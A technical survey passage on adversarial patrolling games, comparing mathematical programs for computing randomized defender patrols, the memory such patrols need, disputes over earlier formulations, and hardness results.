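Basilico and colleagues avoid the high powers by adding unknowns. Let G_k(i, j; t) be the probability that the defender, having left i, is at j after k moves without having visited t. Their program for targets on whose worth the players agree is to

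- maximise u
- subject to G_1(i, j; t) = σ(i, j) for j other than t,
- G_k(i, j; t) = the sum of G_{k−1}(i, x; t) × σ(x, j) over the vertices x other than t, for each k from 2 to d(t),
- P(t | i) = 1 − the sum of G_{d(t)}(i, j; t) over the vertices j other than t,
- u ≤ (the total worth of all targets) − α(t) × (1 − P(t | i)) for every target t and vertex i,
- with the σ(i, j) being probabilities that add up to 1 at each vertex and are 0 where there is no edge.

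The third line is a bilinear constraint because each term multiplies two unknowns. The program contains the same information as the first-visit recursion, but describes the patrols that have not yet reached the target. As printed, the equations for G omit the case where the defender starts at t, although the bounds on u depend on it.

The price of the lower degree is size. The number of G unknowns grows like

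number of targets × (number of vertices)² × attack duration.

With 75 vertices, 15 targets and an attack duration of 20, there are about 1.7 million of these unknowns. If the defender chooses its next move based on the last l vertices instead of only the current one, the number of vertices is raised to the power 2l instead of squared, because G is then indexed by a window of l vertices at both ends. With ten fully connected vertices, all of them targets, and an attack duration of 3, there are 3,000 unknowns for l = 1, 300,000 for l = 2 and 30 million for l = 3. Basilico and colleagues consider the program practically intractable beyond l = 1.

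### How large a patrol it can plan

Even with l = 1, the program by itself is practical only for small graphs. On corridors (line-shaped graphs), Basilico and colleagues could solve it for up to 40 vertices with 4 targets. On closed loops, the computer ran out of memory at 44 vertices. They therefore shrink the game first, in three ways.

An attack can be removed if another attack always beats it. If every short enough route from v to t passes through v′, the defender is less likely to reach t in time from v than from v′, so attacking t when the defender is at v beats attacking it when the defender is at v′. In a corridor, this leaves only attacks made when the defender is at one of the two ends. It removed about 95% of the attacks on average and never left more than 12. In a loop, which has no ends, it removed about 41%.

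They also remove vertices that lie on no shortest path between two targets, because visiting them never helps.

Finally, Basilico and colleagues merge moves, so that the defender commits to walking from one vertex to another without turning back. This leaves the program with fewer unknowns, but the attacker may be able to exploit its knowledge of the next few moves. They give conditions under which a merger does not leave the defender worse off. They also use larger mergers, which may leave the defender worse off but do not make an attack on any target certain to succeed.

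| Layout | Largest case with lossless reductions | Largest case with lossy reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 200 vertices, 100 targets | not needed |
| Closed loop | 44 vertices, 13 targets | 84 vertices, 42 targets |
| Arbitrary graph | 75 vertices, 15 targets | 166 vertices, 30 targets |

The paper describes the results in the middle column as optimal, but its method does not rule out a better memoryless patrol. Although the reductions preserve the program's optimum, SNOPT, the solver used for the products, searches only for a local optimum.

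They report that the lossy solutions achieve at least 86% of the best payoff possible for a defender with a longer memory. The defender's payoff counts the value of every target that survives, and the attacker strikes only one, so percentages like this are higher than the corresponding capture probabilities would suggest. With 30 equal targets, a defender who never stops an attack still keeps 97% of the total value.

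### Switches for the attacker's choices

Vorobeychik and colleagues wanted a program that also covers an impatient attacker, players with different interests, travel costs, and several patrollers. With several patrollers, a position is the set of vertices they occupy. They can move from one position to another if each patroller can follow an edge to a vertex in the new set, with no two going to the same vertex. The number of positions grows quickly, and three boats among 20 targets have 1,140.

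If the players' interests differ, the program has to work out what the attacker does and not only what it gains. It does this with unknowns that can only be 0 or 1. Let V(s) be the attacker's expected gain when the defender is in state s, R(s) its gain from striking at once, and b(s) a switch that is 1 if it waits. With N a very large number, the constraints are

- 0 ≤ V(s) − R(s) ≤ N × b(s),
- 0 ≤ V(s) − γ × (the sum of σ(s, s′) × V(s′) over the next states s′) ≤ N × (1 − b(s)).

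If b(s) is 0, the first line forces V(s) to equal the gain from striking, and the second requires only that waiting be no better. If b(s) is 1, the roles are reversed. A second set of switches picks the target in the same way, and both sets determine the defender's payoff. The result is a mixed-integer non-linear program, which is difficult because it has both whole-number unknowns and products of unknowns.

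To remove the products, Vorobeychik and colleagues allow each move probability only a few values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A switch d for each value records whether the defender uses it. Each product then has the form d × V, and one can replace it with a new unknown y that satisfies

- V − N × (1 − d) ≤ y ≤ V + N × (1 − d),
- −N × d ≤ y ≤ N × d.

The first line makes y equal to V when d is 1, and the second makes y equal to 0 when d is 0. All the constraints are now linear, and solvers for mixed-integer linear programs can prove that a solution is the best on the grid.

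The grid lowers protection slightly. On the three vertices with an attack duration of 2, a grid of tenths excludes the uniform patrol, which chooses each move with probability 1/3. A patrol on the grid that stays with probability 0.3, goes clockwise with probability 0.4 and anticlockwise with probability 0.3 has a protection of 0.54 instead of 0.556. Vorobeychik and colleagues tried grids of up to 50 intervals on graphs of 5 to 50 targets, and ten intervals were enough in every case.

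When the players' interests are directly opposed, the defender does not need the switches and can use the linear program for an impatient attacker's best response. However, σ is now unknown, so the program still contains products of unknowns.

| Program | Solver | Size and time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer non-linear | KNITRO | 9 targets in nearly 300 seconds |
| Mixed-integer linear, on a grid | CPLEX | 9 targets in under 2 seconds, near its limit at 50 |
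| Non-linear, for opposed interests | IPOPT | 1,000 targets in under 200 seconds |

The results are averages over random target values. On the small graphs where all three programs finished, they limited the attacker to about the same gain. IPOPT guarantees only a local optimum, and the grid program does not have this limitation, so the similar gains are some evidence that local optima did little harm. The non-linear program was faster on simple cycles than on random graphs.

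The figure of 1,000 targets is for attacks that last one step, which are a much easier case. With one-step attacks and opposed interests, patrolling is a zero-sum stochastic game, for which Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953. The attacker's gain at each vertex i satisfies

V(i) = the minimum, over the defender's moves from i, of the larger of
(a) the largest value of α(t) × (1 − σ(i, t)) over all t and
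(b) γ × the sum of σ(i, j) × V(j) over all j.

The computation starts with any guess for V on the right-hand side. With V fixed, each product contains only one unknown, so finding the minimum at each vertex is a small linear program, and its solution gives the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 about 135 rounds reduce it a thousandfold.

This fails for longer attacks because the defender doesn't know whether an attack is under way. The defender's move from j has to work against both an attack that begins now and one that began a step earlier, when the defender left i. The best choice at j therefore depends on where the defender may have come from, and it can't be found one vertex at a time.

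Vorobeychik and colleagues also ran the non-linear program with an attack duration of 3 and ten targets, for defenders who remember one, two or three vertices:

| Vertices remembered | Attacker's expected gain | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 0.48 | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1,325 seconds |

Each gain has a margin of error of 0.01, so the last row may not be a real improvement, and it takes about 185 times as long to compute as the row above. The time grows this fast even though the program is smaller than the bilinear one. It records only which target the defender reaches, not the whole window at the end, so on ten fully connected vertices with a window of three it needs at most 30,000 capture unknowns.

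### The dispute over the earlier formulation

Vorobeychik, An and Tambe argued in *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks* that the program Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni published in 2009 considers only some of the attacker's strategies and may contain extraneous constraints that make the solution suboptimal.

To compare the programs, they gave the attacker unlimited patience, made every attack last one step, and assumed that the defender and attacker had opposed interests. On random graphs of 5 to 20 targets, the attacker gained clearly less against their program than against the earlier one, but the difference shrank as the graphs grew. On a large sparse graph, the defender is sooner or later at least two moves from the most valuable target, so a patient attacker gets it under either program. *Stochastic Stackelberg Games, with Applications to Adversarial Patrolling* (Vorobeychik,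 An and colleagues, 2012, talk slides) describes the earlier formulation as clearly suboptimal even without discounting. The 2014 article repeats the comparison and puts the explanation in an online supplement.

The first objection matters little if the attacker is patient. In the 2009 program, the attacker chooses which target to strike and where the defender must be when the strike begins. If the patrol keeps returning to every vertex, choosing the best such pair and waiting for the defender to reach that position is already a best response.

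The second objection is stronger. The extraneous constraints most likely arise because the program requires good protection wherever the defender is, including at vertices that the patrol never visits. Suppose that A and B are worth 1 each and C is worth 0.1, and that an attack takes one step. The defender can stay anywhere and can move between A and B and between A and C, but not between B and C. A defender who chooses between A and B with equal probability at each step limits the attacker's expected gain to 1/2. But if the defender were ever at C, an attack on B would be certain to succeed. The constraint for C and B therefore sets the attacker's gain to 1 for every patrol, so the program's objective is no better for the good patrol than for any other.

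The program of Vorobeychik and colleagues avoids this because it has a separate unknown V for each vertex. In the example, V is 1/2 at A and B and 1 at C, and the value at C does not affect a defender who starts at A.

In their 2012 article, Basilico and colleagues call a solution inconsistent if the attacker's best response is to wait for the defender at a vertex the defender never visits. They discard such a solution and solve the game again without one target, which the defender gives up. They try this for each target in turn and, if necessary, for smaller and smaller sets of the remaining targets. With 15 targets, there are up to 32,767 sets to try.

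The remedy can stop too early. They state a lemma that once a solution is consistent, no smaller set of targets gives a better one. In the example, all patrols score the same in the first program, including one that sometimes visits C. That patrol is consistent, so the procedure would accept it and concede 1 instead of 1/2. The lemma therefore fails at least when several patrols tie, and the objection still applies to the improved version.

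The rival program also has a weakness, because it minimises the sum of V over all vertices while the defender cares only about the starting vertex. This does no harm for one-step attacks, because a single patrol minimises every V at once. For longer attacks, no single patrol is guaranteed to do this, and the program may reduce protection at vertices the patrol uses in order to increase it elsewhere. Vorobeychik and colleagues solved the same problem when they extended their model to a defender who pays to build the edges. They gave the starting vertex nearly all the weight, and the same weighting could be used here.

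*Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) gives an earlier version for longer attacks. It also overstates the capture probability, because it counts a second visit to the target as well as the first. For the uniform patrol on three vertices, it gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 instead of 5/9. The 2014 version counts only first visits.

### When the problem is convex again

Some changes to the attacker's payoff make the problem easy. The best known uses the mean hitting time, the average number of moves the defender needs to reach a randomly chosen vertex, counting zero if it is already there. This is a convex function of the move probabilities if the share of time the defender spends at each vertex is fixed in advance and the patrol is reversible, meaning that in the long run it goes from i to j as often as from j to i. Under these conditions, the mean hitting time is, apart from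 a constant, the trace of the inverse of a symmetric matrix whose entries are linear in the move probabilities, and such a trace is convex. Standard software can therefore find the minimum and prove that it is optimal.

Without reversibility, the mean hitting time need not be convex. On three vertices, it is 1 for each of the two cycles, since a defender on either cycle reaches the three vertices after 0, 1 and 2 moves. The average of the two cycles is the patrol that moves to each of the other two vertices with probability 1/2. Its mean hitting time is 4/3, whereas convexity would require at most 1.

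A patrol that minimises the mean hitting time may not protect well against an attacker who needs a fixed number of steps. Among reversible patrols with equal shares, the one that never stays put has the lowest mean hitting time, 4/3 compared with 2 for the uniform patrol. But when an attack takes 2 steps, the uniform patrol protects better against an attacker who sees the path.

In the model of Yang and colleagues, an attacker who faces no penalty for being caught stays until the defender arrives and gains α(t) in every step, so hitting times are the right measure for this attacker. They prove that the best memoryless patrol then minimises either an expected hitting time or an expected return time, depending on what the attacker sees, and that one can compute it efficiently.

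The simplest case is an attacker who strikes a target while the defender is on it, without knowing whether the defender is about to stay or leave. The expected time until the next visit is 1/w(t), where w(t) is the share of the defender's time spent at t, so the attacker's expected gain is α(t)/w(t). The defender should make the shares as nearly proportional to the worths as the graph allows, which is a linear program in the flows along the edges. With worths of 2, 1 and 1 on three fully connected vertices, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the expected gain is 4 at every target. If the best flows are disconnected, a very small extra flow can join them while barely raising the attacker's gain.

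If the attacker sees nothing, the relevant measure is the hitting time from a random moment of the patrol. For each target, this time is convex under the same conditions as the mean, so its maximum over the targets is convex too.

If there is a penalty for being caught, Yang and colleagues find that the problem is not convex in general.

Nor does reversibility help when the attack duration is fixed. If a patrol is reversible with equal shares, the chance that the defender returns to A within two moves is

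σ(A, A) + σ(A, B)² + σ(A, C)².

The defender needs a sum of squares to be large. A convex program can keep such a sum below a limit but not above one, because the average of two patrols that meet a lower limit may fall below it.

### Dynamic programming with commitment

Shapley's method is a form of dynamic programming that applies only when the players' interests are opposed. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) extends dynamic programming to games in which one player commits first and the players have different goals.

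The ordinary method fails there because a promise about the last step can change what the other player does in the first step. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Working backwards, each player expects the other to stop at the next turn, so the first player stops at once and gets 1. A player who can commit to letting the pot grow does better. With a planning horizon of six steps, the new method finds a commitment worth 4.67 to that player.

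Dibangoye and colleagues replace the state of the game with what they call a credible set. Once the defender has fixed its plan for the first few steps, each way the attacker might have acted gives a probability distribution over what has happened so far. The credible set contains all of these distributions. The current credible set and the next step of the plan together determine the next credible set. They wait until the end to work out which distribution the attacker would have preferred, and break ties in the defender's favour.

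They prove that this reformulation loses nothing. The sets grow quickly, so the method drops any distribution that leaves both players no better off than another one with the same probabilities for the current state. It then samples credible sets and solves a mixed-integer linear program at each to improve the plan. The possible loss shrinks as the sample covers the space of credible sets more closely.

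One of their five test games is a patrolling game from earlier work by Vorobeychik and Singh. Every method that finished within ten minutes gave the defender the same payoff, 0, so the test separates them only by speed:

| Method | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Credible sets, plan depends on the history | 0.04 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Credible sets, plan depends on the current state | 0.02 seconds | 4 seconds |
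| Ordinary backward calculation | 0.02 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| One linear program per attacker plan | over 10 minutes | over 10 minutes |
| One mixed-integer linear program | over 10 minutes | over 10 minutes |

The last two methods list the players' plans in full, and they finished only when the game had a single step. Dibangoye and colleagues attribute the equal payoffs to the players' opposed interests, because the ordinary backward calculation is already correct in that case. In this test the new method is slower and no better. It has an advantage when the players' interests differ without being directly opposed, as in a test game called Match. With three steps, its history-dependent plan gets 0 there, while every other method that finished gets −1,000. A patrol whose two players value the targets differently might be such a case, but the patrolling test doesn't include one.

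The method also assumes that both players see the full state of the game. An attack that lasts several steps would have to be part of the state, so the defender would see it begin. The current theory therefore suits attacks that succeed or fail in one step, where the products caused the least trouble anyway. Dibangoye and colleagues mention a possible extension to games in which the players see only part of the state.

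## How much of its past route the defender must remember

Most of the programs so far compute a memoryless patrol, because each additional vertex the defender remembers multiplies the number of unknowns. On some graphs a memoryless patrol protects as well as one with memory, but on others it loses almost all of that protection.

### Four kinds of memory

Patrols differ in what the defender's next move may depend on.

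- In a memoryless strategy, it depends on the current vertex.
- In a window strategy, it depends on the last k vertices.
- In a clock-based strategy, it depends only on the number of steps so far, counted in a cycle of fixed length. The odd-even patrol on three vertices is an example, with a cycle of two steps.
- In a finite-memory strategy, it depends on the current vertex and a stored memory value, which the defender updates as it moves.

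Finite-memory strategies include the other three, since the defender can store a window or a clock reading as its memory value. A clock-based defender ignores where it is, so it needs a graph on which it can always make the move set for the current time.

The smallest case where a window helps has two targets, A and B, at the ends of a line, with one vertex X between them. The defender has to move at every step, an attack takes four steps, and the attacker sees which way the defender sets out. Walking from A to B and back takes four steps and stops every attack. The defender at X only needs to know which end it came from, so a window of two vertices is enough. A memoryless defender chooses its direction at X without this information. If it goes to A with probability p, an attack on A that begins as it sets out for B succeeds with probability 1 − p, and an attack on B that begins as it sets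 out for A succeeds with probability p, so its protection is at most 1/2.

### The golden-ratio patrol

The odd-even patrol has a protection of about 0.618 on three equal targets, compared with 5/9 for the uniform patrol. It combines two simpler patrols. A defender who alternates between A and B protects both perfectly when attacks take two steps, and one who stays at C protects C perfectly. At each step, the odd-even defender follows the alternating patrol with probability p and otherwise goes to C.

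In any two successive steps, the alternation prescribes A once and B once, so the defender visits each of them with probability p. It misses C only if it follows the alternation both times, so it visits C with probability 1 − p². A larger p helps A and B and hurts C. The best choice makes all three equal:

p = 1 − p², and so p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

This number is the inverse of the golden ratio. The patrol beats the uniform one because it wastes fewer moves on repeat visits. A uniform defender visits the same target twice in two moves with probability 1/3, while the odd-even defender does so only at C, with probability 0.382², or 0.146.

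### Five vertices and no window long enough

Brázdil and colleagues use a larger game to separate clocks from windows. It has five targets of equal worth, and the defender can go from any of them to any other or stay put. Attacks on A and B take two steps, and attacks on K, L and M take three. The optimal patrol repeats a cycle of six steps, and at each step the defender chooses between two targets with probability 1/2 each:

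| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick target | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Slow target | K | L | M | K | L | M |

In any two successive steps, the defender has one chance of 1/2 to visit A and one to visit B. In any three successive steps, it has one such chance to visit each of K, L and M. The protection is therefore 1/2, and a general upper bound shows that no patrol does better. A uniform defender achieves only 0.36.

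No window strategy reaches 1/2. Brázdil and colleagues prove that once an optimal defender has visited every target, it must behave like the clock-based patrol from then on. But that patrol's random choices will sometimes favour the quick targets so many times in a row that the defender walks A, B, A, B for longer than its window. The defender can then still tell which quick target comes next but not which slow one, and the attacker can wait for this to happen.

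The five-vertex game is a counterexample to a claim by Basilico and colleagues that any game without a time limit has some window length beyond which the defender gains nothing more. They cited general results from game theory but gave no full proof. If the claim were true, a long enough window would give the defender an exact optimum, and the only reason to choose a shorter one would be to save computing time.

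The refutation concerns exact optimality, and a long window can still come close. On the three equal targets, a defender with a window of two vertices can use these probabilities:

| Last vertices | Next A | Next B | Next C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| B | 0.618 | 0 | 0.382 |
| A, then C | 0.464 | 0.155 | 0.382 |
| B, then C | 0.155 | 0.464 | 0.382 |
| C, then C | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.382 |

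This patrol follows the odd-even pattern while the defender can still tell from the window which step the patrol is on, and gradually abandons the pattern during a run of visits to C. Its protection is 0.559, slightly more than 5/9. A longer window lets the defender abandon the pattern more slowly. With a window of k vertices, the protection is at least 0.618 − 0.118/k, so ten vertices give at least 0.606. The same technique works in the five-vertex game, where the protection of window patrols approaches 1/2 as the window grows but never reaches it.

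The table also contradicts Basilico and colleagues' claim that on a fully connected graph no window does better than drawing every move from one fixed distribution. For three equal targets, the best such distribution is uniform, which gives 5/9.

It is less clear whether long windows come arbitrarily close to the optimum in every game. Klaška and colleagues answer "NO?" on a conference poster about *Regstar*.

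Clocks also save memory. Kučera and Lamser describe 30 fully connected targets, where the defender has two moves to stop an attack on ten of them and four moves for the other twenty. They split the ten into two groups of five and the twenty into four groups of five. At each step, the defender takes the next group of each kind in rotation and draws uniformly from their ten targets. This catches an attack on any target with probability 1/10 and needs four memory values, whereas remembering just the last two vertices would take 900. Kučera and Lamser estimate that the best possible probability is close to 4/39, or 0.103.

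### Where a clock is not enough

Kučera and Lamser also give a game in which the defender needs to know both its position and something about its past. The game has five fully connected targets, a to e. Under their timing rules, an attack on the vertex where the defender stands always fails, and the defender has two moves to stop an attack anywhere else. Two moves reach at most two of the four other targets, so at least one of those targets is reached with probability at most 1/2, and the protection is therefore at most 1/2.

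The defender reaches 1/2 by keeping the other four vertices in two pairs, a first and a second. It moves to a random member of the first pair. The second pair then becomes the first, and the vertex the defender just left forms the new second pair with the vertex it did not choose. In its next two moves, the defender therefore visits each of the other four vertices with probability 1/2.

A clock-based defender achieves at most 2/5 here. If the defender ever has a choice between two vertices at some point of the cycle, the attacker can pick any of the five targets and wait until the defender is somewhere else at that point. The defender's next two moves don't depend on where it is, so their probabilities of reaching the five targets sum to at most 2, and at least one target is reached with probability at most 2/5. If the defender never has a choice, its route is fixed and at every step some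 target is unprotected.

Windows also fail in this game. Suppose the random choices make the defender walk a, c, b over and over:

| Defender at | a | c | b | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses next between | c, d | b, e | a, d | c, e | b, d | a, e |

The route repeats every three steps, but the choices repeat only every six. A defender who sees only a long run of a, c, b therefore cannot tell whether the alternative to c is d or e. Kučera and Lamser prove that every optimal patrol with a window would have to make these same choices, so no patrol with a window reaches 1/2.

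### Existence and approximation

Brázdil and colleagues prove that an optimal patrol always exists by taking a limit. They start with a sequence of patrols whose protection approaches the value of the game. After any history, each patrol in the sequence prescribes a probability distribution over a finite set of vertices, so they can choose a subsequence whose distributions converge after every history. The limits of these distributions define the optimal patrol.

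If this limit patrol fell short of the value, some attacker would do better against it than the value allows, and almost all of that advantage would come from attacks within some finite number of steps. Patrols late in the sequence behave almost exactly like the limit over those steps, so that attacker would also do too well against them, which contradicts how the sequence was chosen. The proof shows that an optimal patrol exists, but not how much memory it needs.

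The same paper shows that finite memory comes as close to the optimum as one likes. Only the next few moves matter for any one attack, up to the longest attack duration d. Brázdil and colleagues describe the defender's intentions for those moves by a plan, which lists

- its current vertex,
- the probabilities of its next move,
- the chance of visiting each target within k moves, for every k up to d.

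Rounding the probabilities leaves only finitely many possible plans. The defender can then use its current plan as its memory value, provided that the plans it may adopt after a move agree with the one it had before. This condition is the same first-visit recursion, applied to plans instead of states.

For three vertices, an attack duration of 2 and an error of 0.01, their bound on the number of plans is about 600¹², or 2 × 10³³, even ignoring the constant in the exponent. The odd-even patrol is exactly optimal with two memory values.

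In *Regstar*, Klaška and colleagues prove the approximation result for graphs with long edges and for a defender who may overlook an attack. They present it as the answer to an open question, although the 2015 paper had already proved it for edges of one step. Their proof starts from an optimal patrol. For every history, they draw the tree of possible continuations up to the longest attack duration, with the probability of each move. Two histories are similar if they end at the same vertex and their trees differ only slightly. Only finitely many trees can all differ from one another by more than this, so every long enough history has an earlier part that is similar to the whole. When the defender reaches such a history, it resets its memory to the earlier part and continues from there.

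When the patrol goes back to a similar earlier history, an attack in progress meets almost the same next moves as it would have otherwise. Going back also causes no lasting loss of protection, because after every history an optimal patrol still protects every target at least as well as the value of the game. The smaller the differences that Klaška and colleagues allow between similar histories, the closer the folded patrol comes to the optimum, and the more memory it needs.

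Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling*, prove the same existence and approximation results for attacks whose damage grows until the defender arrives.

It is not known whether there is always an exactly optimal finite-memory patrol. Brázdil and colleagues were tempted to expect one but could not prove it, because the memory needed might keep growing as the error shrinks. Klaška and colleagues called the question a challenging open problem in 2021, and gave the answer "YES?" on their poster. In their 2026 conference paper, Kůr and colleagues still write "if there is an optimal finite-memory strategy".

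### Players who discount differently

If the players differ in how patient they are, a defender may need memory even when attacks last one step. Vorobeychik and colleagues give a game with two targets worth 1 each and a third vertex worth nothing. The defender starts at target 1 and can stay, move between the two targets, or go to the third vertex, from which it can never return. Each step of delay cuts a loss to a tenth of its value for the defender, but cuts the attacker's gain only to nine tenths.

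This defender wants the attacker to wait, and can make it wait by guaranteeing it a success later. Suppose the defender divides its next two moves evenly between the targets and then leaves for the third vertex. The attacker can strike now for an expected gain of 1/2, or wait two steps for a certain gain worth 0.9², or 0.81. It waits, and the defender's loss is 0.1², or 0.01. A memoryless defender cannot count its moves, so it can only leave with a fixed probability on each move.

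Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that memoryless patrols can be arbitrarily bad, but their proof contains two errors. They state that every memoryless patrol loses at least 0.08, but the inequality behind this figure is in the wrong direction. They also assume that the defender loses nothing by treating the two equal targets alike. A memoryless defender that treats them differently can lose only about 0.002, less than the 0.01 lost by the patrol with memory. At target 1, this defender divides its moves evenly between the targets. At target 2, it stays with probability 0.3, returns to target 1 with probability 0.3 and leaves for good with probability 0.4. The attacker still prefers to wait.

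The conclusion is still correct, because a defender with memory can reduce its loss far below 0.01. It can guard the targets for six moves before it leaves, since waiting is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 to the attacker, which is still more than an immediate 1/2. The defender's loss is then one millionth, far less than with any memoryless patrol. If later losses matter even less to the defender, the ratio between the losses without and with memory grows without limit.

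### Why 99% and a gap of 100% are both right

Basilico and colleagues report that memoryless patrols achieve at least 99% of the payoff of the best patrols with longer memory. Klaška and colleagues write in *Regstar* that the gap can be as large as 100%. The results differ mainly because Basilico and colleagues define payoff as the total worth of the surviving targets, while Klaška and colleagues measure how well the defender protects the target under attack.

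A long line with a target at each end shows the difference. With 11 vertices and an attack duration of 20, a defender who walks back and forth stops every attack. A memoryless defender who turns either way with equal probability at every inner vertex has only a 0.053 probability of getting from one end to the other in time. It still keeps one target for certain, so its payoff is 53% of the best. Basilico and colleagues use such lines to prove that a memoryless patrol can score as little as half the best payoff. As the line grows, the capture probability of even the best memoryless patrol approaches 0. Their printed proof swaps the number of vertices and the attack duration, but the argument is sound once this is corrected.

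Half is also the worst score an optimal defender can get on this scale. If one target is worth more than all the others together, the defender can stay there. Otherwise, losing any single target leaves at least half the total value.

In the *Regstar* experiments, memory helped most in an office building with ten equally valuable offices along one corridor. Klaška and colleagues set the attack duration to 112, exactly the time a perfect tour of the offices takes. With one memory value per vertex (no memory of the route), the best patrol they found had a protection of 0.34. Two values gave 0.50, three gave 0.55, and four gave perfect protection. On the scale of Basilico and colleagues, the memoryless patrol would score 93%, because the attacker gains on average 66 out of a total worth of 1,000.

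| Patrol | Capture probability in the worst case | Share of total worth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Line of 11 vertices, random turns | 0.05 | 53% |
| Line of 11 vertices, back and forth | 1 | 100% |
| Ten offices, one memory value | 0.34 | 93% |
| Ten offices, four memory values | 1 | 100% |

The scale does not explain everything, since 93% is still well below 99%, and the graphs also matter. Basilico and colleagues tested maps with 40 to 75 vertices, of which 5% to 20% were targets chosen at random. They chose the shortest attack durations for which a perfect patrol with memory exists, which they regarded as the worst case for memoryless patrols. In the office building, the defender also has to remember which doors along the corridor it has visited. The attacker there is also stronger, because it sees which edge the defender will take next.

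Memory matters less when the defender can go straight from any target to any other. On the Montreal cash machines, giving the defender four memory values instead of one raised the best score from 64 to 81.

With 15 equal targets, even a score of 99% means that the attacker succeeds 15% of the time.

### Choosing the memory automatically

Programs that compute finite-memory patrols take the number of memory values at each vertex as an input. Too few values rule out good patrols, and too many make the search slow. The number needed depends on how long attacks take as well as on the graph. Kůr and colleagues give the example of a centre X with three targets around it, each one step away. If every attack takes six steps, the defender can visit the targets in turn, and it needs three memory values at X to know which comes next. If attacks on target 1 take four steps and the other attacks take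 eight, the defender has to return to target 1 after every visit to another target, which requires four memory values at X and two at target 1.

Their method reads the need for memory from the point where a memoryless patrol stops improving. In the line A–X–B, the attacks on A and B succeed with probabilities 1 − p and p, and the search stops at p = 1/2. To see why, write p in terms of two unrestricted numbers, x_A and x_B, so that raising x_A makes A more likely and raising x_B makes B more likely. In the standard form, called softmax, p is e^(x_A) divided by the sum of e^(x_A) and e^(x_B). The gradient lists how fast an attack's expected gain changes with each number:

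| Attack | Change with x_A | Change with x_B |
|---|---|---|
| On A, as the defender leaves X for B | −p(1 − p) = −1/4 | p(1 − p) = 1/4 |
| On B, as the defender leaves X for A | p(1 − p) = 1/4 | −p(1 − p) = −1/4 |

The two gradients are exact opposites, so any change that makes one attack less likely to succeed makes the other more likely to succeed, and the expected loss stays at 1/2. With a second memory value at X, the defender can go to B if it came from A and to A if it came from B, which reduces the loss to 0. At A and B it has only one possible move, so more memory there would change nothing.

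The general method works in rounds:

1. Give every vertex one memory value, and let an existing program look for the best patrol, for example by gradient ascent.
2. Collect the attacks whose expected gain is within 25% of the largest.
3. For each of these attacks and each state, meaning a vertex with a memory value, note which of the defender's choices there would raise the attacker's gain and which would lower it.
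4. Replace each state by as many states as there are different patterns of rises and falls.
5. Search again with the new memory, and continue for as long as the patrol improves.

The method uses a 25% margin because a numerical search rarely makes the worst attacks exactly equal. Kůr and colleagues found by experiment that this margin reliably included all the attacks that mattered. If the number of states would exceed a set limit, they keep the patterns with the largest total expected gain and at least one pattern for every state. Each search starts again from random probabilities, because starting from the previous patrol brought no significant advantage.

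The method was tested on more than 50 graphs, with attacks that succeed or fail at a fixed moment, attacks that the defender may overlook, and attacks whose damage grows with time. Each setting had 200 runs of at most 180 seconds, with up to 300 states. The method was compared with giving every vertex the same number of memory values, from one to eight, and with an expert-devised rule that gives each vertex as many values as it has outgoing edges.

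On offices with two floors, four memory values per vertex are enough for a perfect patrol. The automatic method and the expert rule both found one within the time limit, but no run that gave every vertex the same amount of memory did. On star-shaped graphs designed to need a lot of memory, the expert rule assigned too little, but the automatic method consistently found the optimum. On random maps of open terrain, extra memory did not help. The expert rule created so many states that the search found no good patrols, while the automatic method kept the memory small.

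The memoryless patrol did worse than the expert rule on large airports, in a test with 19 halls and 38 targets where damage grows with time. Kůr and colleagues attribute this to the damage measure having no upper limit, which makes the search for a memoryless patrol slow to converge. They expect a measure with a limit to help but have not tested one.

The method also cannot reduce memory. Every state keeps at least one pattern, so a vertex that receives too many values in an early round keeps them. The method does not guarantee that the final patrol is close to optimal. In most of the comparisons, the scores are relative to the best memoryless patrol found or to a known tour, and the time limit puts assignments with many states at a disadvantage even when a longer search would have found a better patrol.

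## Hardness, solvable cases and upper bounds

Neither the non-linear programs nor the automatic choice of memory shows how far the resulting patrol is from optimal. Whether a fast method could show this depends on which of three problems it has to solve.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much protection does a given patrol offer? | Polynomial time, by the first-visit recursion |
| Is there a patrol that stops every attack? | PSPACE-complete |
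| Which patrol comes within ε of the best protection? | An exponential-time algorithm exists. On n vertices there is no polynomial-time one for ε below 1/(2n), unless P = NP |

### Finding a nearly best patrol

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, and Brázdil and colleagues use this to show that near-optimal patrols are hard to find. Suppose all n vertices are equally valuable targets with an attack duration of n. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a defender who repeatedly walks the cycle stops every attack, so the value of the game is 1.

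Now suppose that the graph has no Hamiltonian cycle, and let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ₊₁ be the next n + 1 vertices on the defender's route. An attack that starts now succeeds unless its target is among v₁ to vₙ, and one that starts a move later succeeds unless its target is among v₂ to vₙ₊₁. If both lists contained all n vertices, vₙ₊₁ would equal v₁, and the defender would have walked a Hamiltonian cycle. So whatever the route, at least one of these 2n attacks succeeds. An attacker who picks one of them uniformly at random therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(2n), and the value is at most 1 − 1/(2n).

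A polynomial-time method that always came closer than 1/(2n) to the best protection could therefore be used to decide whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, by computing the protection of the patrol it returns and checking whether it is above 1 − 1/(2n). Kůr and colleagues cite the same threshold.

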